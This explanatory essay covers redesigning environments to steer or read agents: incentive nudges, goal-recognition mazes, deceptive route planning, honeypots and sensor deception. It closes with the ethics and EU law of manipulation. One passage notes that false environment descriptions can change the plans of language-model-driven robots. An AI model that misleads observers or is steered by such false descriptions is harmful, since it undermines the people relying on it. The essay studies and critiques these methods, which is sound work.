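- A present-biased agent uses *d*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is greater than 0.

The last formula explains why many people would rather have $11 in 101 days than $10 in 100 days, but would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow. With *k* = 1 and time in days, the distant $11 is worth 11/102, or 0.108, and the distant $10 is worth 10/101, or 0.099. A hundred days later, the $10 is worth 10 and the $11 only 5.5. A standard agent never changes its mind like this, because an extra day's wait always multiplies the value by the same γ.

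Yu and Ho give the designer two ways to respond. It can change the rewards before the agent starts, or it can offer a bonus for a particular move when the agent is choosing, which they call an *action nudge*. The bonus has to make up the difference in value, to the agent, between the move it prefers and the move the designer wants. If the agent values going left at 7 and going up at 5, a bonus just above 2 will make it go up. The designer can calculate all these bonuses in advance, then use a linear program to choose which moves to nudge within an average budget.

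Changing the rewards in advance is harder, because one change can affect choices in many places. Finding the best set of changes is NP-hard. Yu and Ho therefore replace the agent's firm choices with probabilities that favour the better moves. A small change in a reward then causes a small change in behaviour, so a program can improve the rewards step by step. The designer spends resources on a nudge every time an agent takes it, whereas one change to the rewards may serve many agents.

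Yu and Ho tested both approaches on 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker earned $0.50, plus a bonus that depended on the points they collected in six games on a ten-by-ten grid. To make the workers short-sighted, Yu and Ho showed them only the rewards in nearby cells. They randomly assigned each worker to play the original games, games with altered rewards, or games with messages offering a bonus for moving in a certain direction.

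| | Original games | Altered rewards | Action nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain for the designer, in points | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Average cost of the changes, in points | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves that the short-sighted model predicted | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that the standard model predicted | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

Each treatment gained about 69 points more than it cost. The designer and the workers wanted the same points, so a designer who believed the workers were fully rational would have changed nothing. That designer's results would therefore have been the same as those in the original games.

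The designs worked even though the short-sighted model mispredicted nearly half of the moves when workers received no nudges. Random moves would match the predicted direction about a quarter of the time, so the model still captures a good deal of the workers' behaviour. Presumably, a worker who strayed from the intended path could often return to it a few moves later.

The experiment is weaker evidence about natural human biases, because the workers couldn't see distant rewards and might have planned perfectly well with a full view of the grid. It shows that a designer who knows more than an agent can guide it, but not whether the same method would help someone who sees a distant reward and gives it too little weight.

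It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the payments. A worker who can see only one step ahead might reasonably take a bonus for going left as a hint that the points are on the left. Yu and Ho suggest that this extra information is why nudged workers followed the predictions more often. Another group that received messages but no bonuses would have helped separate the two effects.

Finally, nobody in the experiment had a reason to resist. In simulations, Yu and Ho found that the designer generally needed a larger budget when the agent's interests were unrelated or opposed to the designer's, but they haven't tested this on people. In the experiment, they also gave the designer a budget large enough to produce the best decisions if workers followed the model, so the gains don't show what a modest budget would achieve.

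### Mazes that reveal where people are going

The experiments of Kasumba and colleagues come closest to testing the airport barrier on people. They believe that they were the first to use human participants to evaluate environment design for goal recognition. Their method has three steps:

1. A program generates a large number of random layouts, 150,000 in one case, and computes the wcd of each for a chosen model of how agents behave.
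2. A neural network learns to predict wcd from the layout alone.
3. For a new layout, the program uses the network to estimate which single change would lower wcd most. It makes that change if it is valid, or else the next best one, and repeats the process until it finds no further improvement.

Each change also carries a penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, a change is worthwhile only if it lowers the predicted wcd by more than half a move. The designer can raise the penalty to get a redesign with fewer changes.

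The network makes the third step fast. With up to 19 changes on a six-by-six grid, the method took about 0.2 seconds and an exhaustive search took about 2 seconds, with similar reductions in wcd. On a 13-by-13 grid, the new method finished within an hour, while the exhaustive search and the pruned search from 2014 did not. It also lowered wcd further than a search that always makes the best single change available. These times exclude generating the layouts and training the network, so the method is most attractive to a designer with many similar environments to improve.

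But its wcd gives a weaker guarantee than the original wcd, because it depends on how accurate the model of behaviour is. As Kasumba and colleagues describe the calculation, the program finds the path that the modelled agent would take to each goal and counts the actions the paths share at the start. It doesn't consider every optimal plan. On the airport grid, a model in which agents always turn as early as possible would give a wcd of 0 without any barrier, although some optimal agents could still hide their goal for four moves.

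To get a realistic model of how people move, the researchers had Mechanical Turk workers play fifteen navigation games each on six-by-six grids. They trained a second neural network on about 70,000 moves by 160 of these workers. It correctly predicted 84% of the moves of 20 other workers, while a model that assumes people always take a shortest path predicted 71%.

The 71% probably overstates how often people walked further than they had to. If two routes are equally short, a model that predicts only one of them will be wrong about a worker who takes the other.

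For the main experiment, Kasumba and colleagues created 30 random grids and prepared four versions of each:

- the original layout;
- a layout from the simpler search, which makes the best single change each time;
- a layout from their method, assuming optimal agents;
- a layout from their method, using the model trained on people.

Two hundred workers were each randomly assigned to one of the four versions and walked to one of two goals in all 30 grids. The main text gives 200 workers for each of the two experiments, but the appendix gives 200 in total, so it is unclear whether the groups were separate. If 200 took part in this experiment, each version had about 50 workers.

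They then counted the actions shared by each pair of workers who had different goals in the same grid. In a quarter of these comparisons, the layouts from their method produced no overlap. The version based on human behaviour generally produced the least overlap. It also gave the best results when a program predicted each worker's goal from the first part of their walk.

The overlap count is the stronger evidence because it depends only on what the workers did. The other measure relies on a program that inferred the goals using the same model of human behaviour as the designer of the best-performing layouts, so an observer with a different model might have found those layouts less helpful. Still, both measures supported the same conclusion.

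The method could make up to 20 changes to a grid of only 36 cells, whereas the airport barrier is a single change. The budget in these grids also limited only the number of changes, not extra walking, so a redesign could make journeys longer. A maze can make goals obvious by forcing everyone down long separate corridors, and it would score well on the overlap count even if the workers disliked it.

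The workers also had an unusually simple task. Each saw only their own goal, and the other goal appeared as a blocked cell, so they couldn't wander towards the wrong goal by mistake or change their minds halfway. That made their goals easier to recognise than those of people who can see several attractive destinations.

### From online games to real places

Both sets of experiments randomly assigned people to environments, which is good evidence that the layouts and offers caused the differences in behaviour. The sizes of the effects are harder to generalise. A gain of 143 points depends on how many points the researchers put on the grid, and the overlap between two walks depends on how far apart the goals are. An airport could not use either figure to estimate how many seconds of warning a barrier would provide.

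In a real hall, a small reduction in ambiguity could still be valuable if staff need only a moment to respond, but even a large one could be worthless if the passenger reaches the gate before they can react. The useful measure would be how much earlier staff can act correctly, weighed against the extra walking and the cost of the redesign.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how long an effect lasts, because workers played only a few games. Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge that they assume behaviour stays the same over time, so that past moves predict later ones well. A commuter who passes the same barrier every day may find a shortcut around it, and a shopper who sees the same coupon every week may start to wait for it. Physical barriers seem likely to keep more of their effect than messages, because people can stop reading a sign but cannot walk through a wall. However, they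 can still change which of the open routes they use.

Transfer to real places is also doubtful. In the games, each person moved alone through a grid toward an assigned goal. Real passengers follow the crowd, stop for coffee, look for a toilet or turn back for a lost child. Some are heading somewhere that isn't on the observer's list of possible goals. A barrier that separates individual walkers might make a crowd queue, with everyone moving in the same direction until the queue clears.

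A field trial could settle much of this. An airport could put up a movable barrier on randomly chosen days, ask passengers afterwards where they were heading, and compare how soon observers guessed correctly with and without the barrier. The trial would also have to record walking times and congestion, and run long enough to show whether regular travellers change their routes.

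## What can an agent do if it knows its environment was designed?

An agent that learns its environment was designed often has no reason to act differently. If there is a barrier just inside the airport entrance, the shortest way to each gate is the same whether an architect put the barrier there to expose passengers' destinations or a cleaner left it there by accident. The knowledge matters if the agent's behaviour will affect later redesigns, or if the agent cares what an observer infers about it.

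Zhang and colleagues describe the one-off case as a game in which the designer moves first by changing the environment, and the agent then makes its best response. The two strategies form a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which means that neither party could do better by changing its own strategy at any possible point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

This rules out empty threats. In the two-route example, route B costs the agent 2 more than route A, so a subsidy of 2.5 is enough to make it switch. The agent could announce that it will refuse anything below 4. But if the designer's final offer is 2.5, the agent gains nothing by refusing and ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had accepted. The designer can therefore ignore the announcement.

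### Holding out for a better offer

An agent can benefit from refusing an offer if the designer will make more offers later. Zhang and colleagues assume in their search that the agent does not look ahead, but an agent that does may act against its immediate interest to influence later changes.

In the search from the earlier example, a trip by route B is worth 8 to the designer, less the subsidy, and the designer wants to be left with at least 1. If the designer always tests the smallest difference in cost that it hasn't ruled out, and the agent keeps refusing, the offers rise from 1.5 to 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and finally 6.5. The next offer, 7.5, would leave the designer only 0.5, so it gives up.

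Suppose also that the subsidy stays fixed once the agent accepts, and that each trip counts for δ times as much as the one before. If the agent accepts an offer of *s*, it gains *s* − 2 on every trip. If it refuses and accepts the next offer, it gains nothing now and *s* − 1 on every later trip. Refusing is better if

δ(*s* − 1) > *s* − 2.

This requires δ to be above 1/3 for the offer of 2.5 and above 7/9 for the offer of 5.5. An agent more patient than that will hold out for 6.5, which gives it 4.5 per trip instead of 0.5. The designer's gain falls from 5.5 per trip to 1.5.

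The agent still ends up on route B, because the offers would stop if it refused 6.5 as well. Zhang and colleagues report more generally that the best response of a sufficiently patient agent leads to the decision the designer wants, if the designer cares only about getting that decision, not about what it costs, and the agent prefers any change to the current environment. Patience matters because a patient agent cares more about the offers it would lose if the designer gave up. In a footnote to their earlier work on policy teaching, Zhang and Parkes say that a simple teaching rule is enough if the designer can afford the incentives that the behaviour requires.

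The result guarantees that the designer gets the decision it wants, but not how much it will have to pay, so it is less useful to a designer with a tight budget. The condition on the agent's preferences also excludes many redesigns. Suppose the designer charges for route A instead of subsidising B. The agent is now worse off whichever route it takes, so it wants the designer to give up. It might keep taking route A and paying the charge for a while, to convince the designer that no affordable charge will make it switch. The result also doesn't cover most goal recognition design, which works by removing actions, because agents have no reason to prefer an environment with fewer actions to the original.

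### The price of hiding a goal

In goal recognition design, an agent may want to keep the observer from learning its goal. On the original grid, it can go straight up the middle column, which hides its goal until the fifth of its six moves and adds no steps to its route. With the barrier at the entrance, every shortest route reveals the goal on the first move, so the agent has to take two extra steps to hide it.

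If each step reduces the agent's reward by 1 and secrecy adds *V*, the agent will take the detour if *V* is above 2. If the detour works only with probability *p*, then *pV* must be above 2. The barrier therefore stops only the agents that value secrecy too little to take the detour. They used to hide their goals because doing so took no extra steps. Agents that value secrecy enough will take the detour and continue to hide their goals.

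An observer who assumes optimal behaviour will misread agents who choose a longer route. Suppose an agent bound for G2 goes left once, up four times and then right three times. Its first five moves are the start of a shortest route to G1, so the observer decides on G1 after the first move. Nothing contradicts this until the sixth move, which leaves the agent only two moves from G2. Without the barrier, the agent would have gone up the middle, and the observer would have known that it couldn't yet tell which goal the agent was heading for.

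Average accuracy can hide this failure. Suppose 100 passengers are heading for each gate, and 5 of those bound for G2 value secrecy enough to take the detour. The observer is right about 195 of the 200 passengers, or 97.5%, but wrong about all 5 who take the detour, so the barrier fails if the airport put it up to catch them.

The designer can make deception take more steps. If three barriers in a row block the upward moves from (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), an agent has to walk to the corner before it can start up the left side. That route to G2 takes 10 moves, so the deception adds four steps instead of two. The agent can still add only two by stepping left and straight back, but it then reveals its goal with five moves left, as early as an honest agent does. Worst-case distinctiveness is 0 with either one barrier or three, so a designer who expects agents to hide their goals should also compare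 how many extra steps hiding takes.

### Planning a deceptive route

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) studies how an agent can find such routes. The agent can use *simulation*, appearing to head for a false goal, or *dissimulation*, obscuring the real one. Going up the left side on the way to G2 is simulation, and going up the middle is dissimulation.

Their observer compares how far the agent is from each goal now with how far it was at the start. The goal with the lowest difference is the most probable. A step is deceptive if the real goal is not the single most probable one after it, and the last such step on a route is its *last deceptive point*. Masters and Sardina give a formula for how close to the real goal this point can be:

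β = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2,

where *a* is the distance from the start to the real goal, *b* is the distance from the start to the decoy and *c* is the distance between the two goals. With several decoys, the agent uses the one that gives the smallest β.

On the grid, *a* and *b* are 6 and *c* is 4, so β is 2. An agent can keep this observer from favouring the real goal until the agent is two moves away from it. The barrier at the entrance changes none of these distances, so β is still 2. The barrier makes deception take more moves but doesn't make the deception end any sooner.

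To end the deception sooner, the designer could close the passage between (1,4) and (2,4) in the top row, in both directions. Both goals are still 6 moves from the entrance, but they are now 6 moves from each other, so β rises to 3. On the agent's final approach, the observer's best guess will be right from two moves away instead of one, however far the agent has walked to deceive it. The observer still can't be certain of its guess, because an agent bound for G1 could visit the area around G2 as a feint, and the observer would wrongly favour G2 while the agent was there.

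Masters and Sardina tested their strategies on 50 problems from video-game maps, with three extra goals added to each. The shortest routes to the real goal had an average length of 215.9. Walking to a decoy first and then to the real goal averaged 375.2, which is 74% longer. The shortest routes that stayed deceptive at every step until the limit averaged 248.7, which is 15% longer. Some agents wouldn't have needed a detour at all, since 40% of the shortest routes to the real goal were still deceptive halfway to the limit.

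These results apply to an observer who doesn't expect deception and sees the agent only once. Masters and Sardina also point out that goal recognition design can help a deceptive agent, because it lets the agent clearly signal a false goal earlier. A false start becomes more convincing as the redesign better separates the honest routes.

### Observers that intervene or learn

An observer may be able to obstruct the agent during its journey. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025), the observer can remove parts of the map or make them harder to cross. The observer chooses the change it expects to raise the agent's path cost most, given its beliefs about the agent's goal.

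The agent then only has to mislead the observer enough to affect this choice. Suppose the observer can add either 6 steps to the route to G1 or 2 steps to the route to G2. If it gives G1 a probability of *p*, it expects to add 6*p* steps with the first change and 2(1 − *p*) with the second, so it obstructs G1 whenever *p* is above 1/4. An agent bound for G2 therefore only has to keep *p* above 1/4, even if G2 still looks more likely than G1, and any extra steps it takes to raise *p* further are wasted.

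Suttle and colleagues plan routes on this principle, using two versions of the objective. One minimises the highest cost the observer expects to be able to impose. The other minimises the cost to the agent of the change the observer will probably choose. In one example, the agent feints to the right so that the observer blocks the right-hand passage and leaves the shortest route to the real goal open.

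They compared these routes with older deceptive methods and with a cautious method that prepares for the worst possible obstruction. The new routes tended to do best when the observer intervened during what they call a *critical deception window*, when both the observer's beliefs and the agent's costs were sensitive to what happened next. The window ran from step 1 to step 5 on one map and from step 19 to step 30 on the other. In the second window, an older method did better after step 26, and results outside the windows were mixed. The experiments illustrate the idea, but two maps are too few to show how often such windows occur. The observer can act against the agent but doesn't suspect a trick, because it still assumes the agent is taking a roughly efficient route to its goal.

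An observer can become suspicious over repeated encounters. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 consecutive journeys on grids with five possible goals. The observer saw the first 40 to 60% of each route and guessed the goal. It then saw the full route and the true goal, and updated its model.

Deceptive routes that followed a fixed pattern worked well at first, but became ineffective as the observer learned to recognise them. An agent that adjusted its route after every journey also fell behind, because the observer had already changed by the time the agent adjusted to it. Cao and colleagues' method adds a second update every two journeys that accounts for how the observer has been learning. It kept the observer's confidence in the true goal lower than any other method did, but its routes were slightly longer.

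The new method didn't stop the observer from improving. In another test, a pirate chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pirate caught agents more often whichever method they used, though the rate rose most slowly for the new one. After every journey, the agent also received the probabilities the observer had given to each goal, an advantage few agents would have in practice. Without that information, it would be harder to stay ahead of the observer.

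### When both sides expect the other to reason

In *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (2017), Ang, Chan and colleagues let both sides plan for each other's strategies. The agent is an attacker, and the defender is both the observer and the designer. The agent's target is drawn at random with probabilities the observer knows, but only the agent learns the result. At every step, the agent moves to a neighbouring location while the observer chooses one target to protect. The observer sees where the agent goes, but the agent can't see which target is protected.

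The observer gains *d* for every step the agent takes and another *q* whenever the observer is protecting the right target. It loses a fixed amount when the agent arrives. The game is zero-sum, so the agent has to weigh the extra steps of a longer route against the risk of being discovered early, and the shortest route may no longer be the best.

The observer should not be predictable either. Suppose that on the airport grid *q* is 10, and the observer protects G1 when the agent is in the two left-hand columns, protects G2 when it is in the two right-hand columns, and tosses a coin when it is in the middle. An agent bound for G2 that goes straight up the middle gives the observer an average of 5 at each of five cells and 10 at the last one, or 35 in total. If it goes up the second column from the left and then crosses over, it gives the observer only 20. The detour takes two extra steps,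 so it is worthwhile if *d* is below 7.5. To discourage the detour, the observer has to protect G2 some of the time even when the agent is on the left.

In equilibrium, the observer randomizes its choices to get the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the agent does. Ang and colleagues find this mixture with a linear program, assuming that the observer's choice depends only on the agent's current position. They show that an agent facing such an observer gains nothing by basing its moves on the past, but they leave open whether the observer could do better by remembering the agent's route. On the grid it plausibly could, since an agent that reaches the top of the middle column from the left has probably detoured on purpose.

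In the design version, the observer can first block a limited number of links between locations, or penalise the agent for crossing them. In one example, there are two equally likely targets, *q* is 10, steps carry no penalty, and the observer can choose three links that each carry a penalty of 10. Choosing the best links raises the observer's expected payoff from 30.0 to 43.3. A faster method, which repeatedly penalises the link the agent is most likely to use, achieves 40.0. The two methods also gave similar payoffs across 1,000 random grids.

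The observer gains 10 whenever the agent crosses a penalised link, because the agent's losses are the observer's gains. The increase from 30.0 to 43.3 may therefore come partly from these penalties and not only from better protection of the right target. Ang and colleagues don't report how much of it comes from the penalties. Making those links impossible to cross would give a clearer test.

### When redesign still works

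A barrier can both remove an option and change what an observer infers from the agent's behaviour. Once the barrier is there, nobody can walk straight up from the entrance, even if they know its purpose. But an observer can reliably infer that a passenger who steps left is heading for G1 only if few passengers bound for G2 have a reason to step left.

The observer can allow for this by treating the step as evidence rather than proof. In the earlier example, 105 passengers step left and 100 of them are bound for G1, so the probability of G1 is about 95%. If half of the passengers bound for G2 took the detour, that probability would fall to 100/150, or 67%. An observer that knows these proportions won't be overconfident, but it learns less from the barrier as more passengers take the detour.

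So the barrier should work well on ordinary passengers, who have little to gain from walking further. Against people determined to hide, the designer needs a change that limits every route, such as a longer path between the goals, or one that makes the drawbacks of hiding outweigh its benefits. The effect of a change to perception depends on what the agent knows. A screen that looks like a wall stops working on anyone who has heard about it, but a sign that correctly marks a dead end still helps a passenger who knows why the airport put it up.

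Even an observer who recognises a detour doesn't learn the reason for it. An attacker might take two extra steps to hide a destination, and so might a patient who doesn't want anyone to know which clinic they are visiting.

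## When is a redesign a misuse of influence?

The mathematics of redesign is the same whether the designer means well or badly. Suppose one goal on the airport grid is a kitchen with a hot stove, and the observer is a carer looking after someone with dementia. With the barrier at the entrance, the carer knows after one step whether to follow. If the goal is instead a meeting of a banned political party and the observer is the secret police, the barrier gives the police the same early warning. The layout that hides goals by sending everyone up the middle column lets a party member get within two moves of the meeting before the police can tell where the member is going, and it hides an intruder heading for a vault just as well.

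Pozanco and colleagues find both kinds of layout with one search, changing only the score it optimizes. The score doesn't include who is watching or what they will do with the answer, so whether a redesign is a misuse of influence has to be judged by what the designer does to the agent and why.

### Shops, a volcano, a decoy and a trap

Pozanco and colleagues suggest that an airport operator might want to force passengers past some shops on the way to their gates. As the distance layouts on the grid showed, the operator can bring passengers somewhat closer to the shops without lengthening their walk, but may get them closer still by making them walk further.

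They also suggest redesigning the area around an erupting volcano so that people reach safety while staying as far from the danger as possible. On the grid, the layout that does this leaves agents only one shortest route.

In the third case, the designer deceives a robot. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) describes an intruder robot trying to reach a protected area. The robot can't observe its own position, so it relies on signals from its surroundings, and its moves sometimes take it somewhere other than intended. The defender knows the robot's decision rule and, before the robot sets out, alters some of the signals, within a budget, to maximize the chance that the robot ends up at a guard tower instead. As with policy teaching, finding the best changes is NP-hard, because the knapsack problem is a special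 case of this task.

In a simulation on a small grid, the robot had an 8.5% chance of reaching the decoy by accident, and altering one signal raised its chance of reaching it to 72%. Rahmani and colleagues didn't test the method on a physical robot, and a real defender would rarely know the decision rule exactly. They also simulated the reverse case, in which an attacker altered the signals to a robot delivering an item and the decoy was a hazardous cell.

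*Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a defensive use of deception. In its example, a thief crosses a showroom to steal a diamond. He believes the automatic doors open at random, but a hidden defender chooses which one opens and steers him into a room he can't escape. Computer security uses a similar deception called a *honeypot*, a fake system that looks real enough for attackers to waste time on it. Placing honeypots in advance is environment design, while the showroom's defender also reacts to what the thief does. In simulated grids, the defender reduced the attacker's expected gain by 52 to 71%, and in some other benchmarks it made capture certain.

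The thief might grow suspicious if the same door kept opening, so the defender limits how long it intervenes. Cates and colleagues assume that he compares his own model of the showroom with one in which every position is equally likely to come next, and becomes suspicious when the second fits events better. This test is too lenient. Suppose there are three doors and 20 possible positions. Each opening has a probability of 1/3 under the thief's model and 1/20 under the other. If the same door opened ten times in a row, his own model would still fit better, although most people would have noticed the pattern by then.

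A redesign might be a misuse of influence if the designer hides it, it works through a false belief, it leaves the agent worse off by the agent's own goals, or the agent can't refuse it. The table applies these four criteria to these cases and to the police barrier.

| Case | Hidden? | False belief? | Worse off? | Unable to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers sent past shops | The purpose may be | No | If the walk is longer | Largely |
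| Evacuees kept from a volcano | No | No | No | Largely |
| Intruder robot led to a decoy | Yes | In effect | Yes | Yes |
| Thief led into a trap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by staying out |
| Party member and police barrier | The purpose may be | No | Not in walking distance | Only by a detour or staying away |

Simply counting features gives the wrong answer about which redesigns are misuses. The two defences against intruders have nearly all of the features, yet few people would object to a showroom trapping a burglar. The police barrier is the worst abuse in the table, even though it has hardly any of them.

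### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion usually works openly by offering reasons, and coercion by restricting options. On this definition, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice.

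It isn't always clear what has to be hidden for influence to count as covert. Passengers can see a barrier but may not know why it is there or who is watching. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem for software. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and it is unclear which kinds of ignorance matter.

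A test that treats any redesign with a hidden purpose as a misuse of influence condemns too much. Emergency planners do no wrong by sending people down a safe road without explaining how they chose it. The test also misses some familiar kinds of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are easy to notice, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the tactic and failed.

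That reply doesn't help with the police barrier. Even if the police put up a notice explaining it, anyone taking the shortest route to the meeting would still reveal their goal. The barrier also doesn't exploit a weakness, because it works on a rational agent who takes the shortest path. The police are learning something they have no right to know, but this isn't manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, and a theory of manipulation isn't designed to cover it.

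Another test is whether the designer could defend its reasons in public. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein endorse what the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity principle, which bars a government from choosing a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. This test deals better with defensive deception, because a showroom can defend its use of trap rooms without revealing which rooms are traps. An airport could say that the shops' rent keeps fares down, and let passengers judge whether that justifies the walk.

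But the verdict depends on what the public will accept. A government whose supporters want the party crushed may be willing to defend the barrier. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the principle for nudges by both governments and private companies, but as a guideline, which either can ignore.

### False beliefs

Deception is a narrower test. Susser and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both treat it as manipulation that gives someone a false belief. The test rightly condemns an attacker who sends a delivery robot into a hazard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* that false descriptions of an environment can also change the plans of robots that use language models, though they change the physical outcome less often.

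However, deception can benefit the person deceived. Suppose people ignore every warning about lava and keep trying to drive home across a bridge in its path. Putting up a false "bridge collapsed" sign might save their lives. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may be justified when it is the only way to save someone in immediate danger, though they expect such cases to be rare.

A designer can also mislead people without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Similarly, an airport that marks the dead end but not a shortcut leaves passengers with an inaccurate picture of the hall.

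Cates and colleagues emphasise that their defender only hides the truth. It lets the thief go on believing that nobody controls the doors, but doesn't tell him that the diamond is somewhere else. In work on deceptive routes, this is called dissimulation rather than simulation. The distinction may matter for the defender's honesty, but it doesn't change which room the thief ends up in.

"Belief" is only a convenient word when applied to the robot. Its program maps the latest signal and a small memory to the next move, and the robot has no view of the world that could be true or false. If the deception wrongs anyone, it wrongs the robot's owner or the people waiting for the delivery.

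### Harm by the agent's own standards

Perhaps a redesign is a misuse when it leaves the agent worse off. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. This definition requires a baseline, and they show that one is hard to choose for a system that recommends content. People's preferences change anyway, so one can't count every change as harm. It also isn't obvious what "without the system" means, because users might otherwise see random posts, posts in date order, or a competitor's recommendations.

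The effect of adding a barrier to an existing hall is easier to judge, because one can compare the hall with how it was before. A new airport has no earlier layout, so how much extra walking the architect imposes depends on which hypothetical layout one compares it with.

Walking distance is also a poor measure of the agent's interests. Both goals are 6 moves away with or without the police barrier, so this measure shows no loss for a party member who is then arrested. It has to include what happens after the observer recognises the goal. The thief presents the opposite problem, because he is much worse off by his own goals, as the defender intended.

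Small harms can also add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) observes that someone whom a platform keeps online when they would rather leave may miss only the chance to do the laundry, but over time they can lose years to scrolling. In an airport, the loss adds up across people. If a route past the shops takes an extra 30 seconds and ten million passengers follow it each year, together they lose about 83,000 hours, though hardly any of them would complain.

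Susser and colleagues argue that the basic harm of manipulation is to autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to decide for reasons that they recognise as their own, whatever the outcome. Someone secretly manipulated into eating well and exercising is healthier but can't understand their own behaviour. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs experimental evidence. This seems right for redesign, because a hidden reason for a barrier doesn't by itself show that passengers have become worse at making decisions.

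One practical check would be to ask people what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social network could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their preferences have changed. An airport could ask passengers whether they would accept a longer walk in exchange for cheaper flights. The answers would be useful evidence, but the operator would still have an incentive to ignore those that cost it money.

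### No way to refuse

A redesign that removes actions limits what people can do whether they like it or not. Carroll and colleagues describe coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. By that standard, the evacuation layout is coercive because it leaves only one shortest route, and so is a hall that funnels everyone past the shops. But closing roads near an erupting volcano is sensible, even if some drivers object.

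The test is too lenient on designs that leave every option open. A website can put the cheapest ticket on the last page of results, where any determined customer could find it. Carroll and colleagues note that search engines effectively determine what their users can choose from, which may give the engines coercive power over anyone who relies on them. The party member can also refuse, in a sense, by taking two extra steps to disguise the route or by staying at home, though staying at home may be what the police want.

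Sunstein defends nudges by arguing that they preserve freedom of choice and are generally transparent. The two belong together because people can't refuse an influence they don't know about. The thief, for example, could turn back at any door if he knew the doors were being used to influence him. But even a nudge that is transparent and easy to refuse may serve a bad purpose.

Philosophers have had similar trouble finding one feature that all manipulation shares. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that some clear cases involve trickery and others involve pressure, so a definition based on only one of them leaves out clear cases of the other. The decoy relies on trickery and the route past the shops relies on pressure, which may explain why a test suited to one works badly on the other.

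### The objection that every environment steers

A defender of redesign might say that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, a surgeon has to describe an operation's results in some order, and any arrangement of an airport's walls will make some goals easier to recognise than others. If people will be steered anyway, it may seem unfair to blame the designer for steering them deliberately.

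The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with an analogy. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Somebody was going to bump the rival anyway, but this doesn't excuse Jones. Similarly, the fact that every hall steers people doesn't justify choosing the one that best exposes a banned party's members.

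The reply shows only that having to build something doesn't justify a designer's objective, which needs a separate justification. Deliberate steering can still be acceptable. Once planners know which roads lead towards the lava, leaving the layout to chance would be worse than choosing it.

The decoy case shows how much depends on that objective. The same program can lead an intruding robot to a guard tower or a delivery robot into a hazard. Both redesigns are hidden, rely on false signals, defeat the robot's purpose and cannot be refused. They differ in whether the robot's owner had a legitimate claim to its success. The thief has no claim to the diamond, but a member of a peaceful party has a strong claim to attend a meeting without the police watching.

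It therefore makes sense to ask first whether the agent is pursuing a goal the designer ought to respect. If so, the four features help show how serious the interference is. If not, the designer still has duties to other people who might be caught by the same design. Rahmani and colleagues list the risk to authorised robots as a possible drawback of altering signals, and a trap room has to be safe for a cleaner who wanders in. People will disagree about which goals deserve respect, and examining the layout can't resolve that disagreement.

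### What European law forbids

European law has no general rule for when a redesign is a misuse of influence. The two provisions that come closest to regulating redesign both focus on whether someone can still make an informed decision.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It forbids anyone to market or use an AI system in a way that meets all of these conditions:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
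- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behavior and actual or likely significant harm, but not a deceptive technique.

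The word "purposefully" raises the question of how software can have a purpose. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if it reasons or plans about how that behaviour affects some objective. A program that searches for the best redesign fits this definition well because it predicts how agents will respond. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that one could also attribute intent to a system based on what its designers or users wanted, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. For most redesigns, significant harm would probably be harder to prove than purpose.

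Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has no such threshold, forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: making some choices more prominent, repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice, and making a service harder to cancel than to join. It exempts small companies and does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law.

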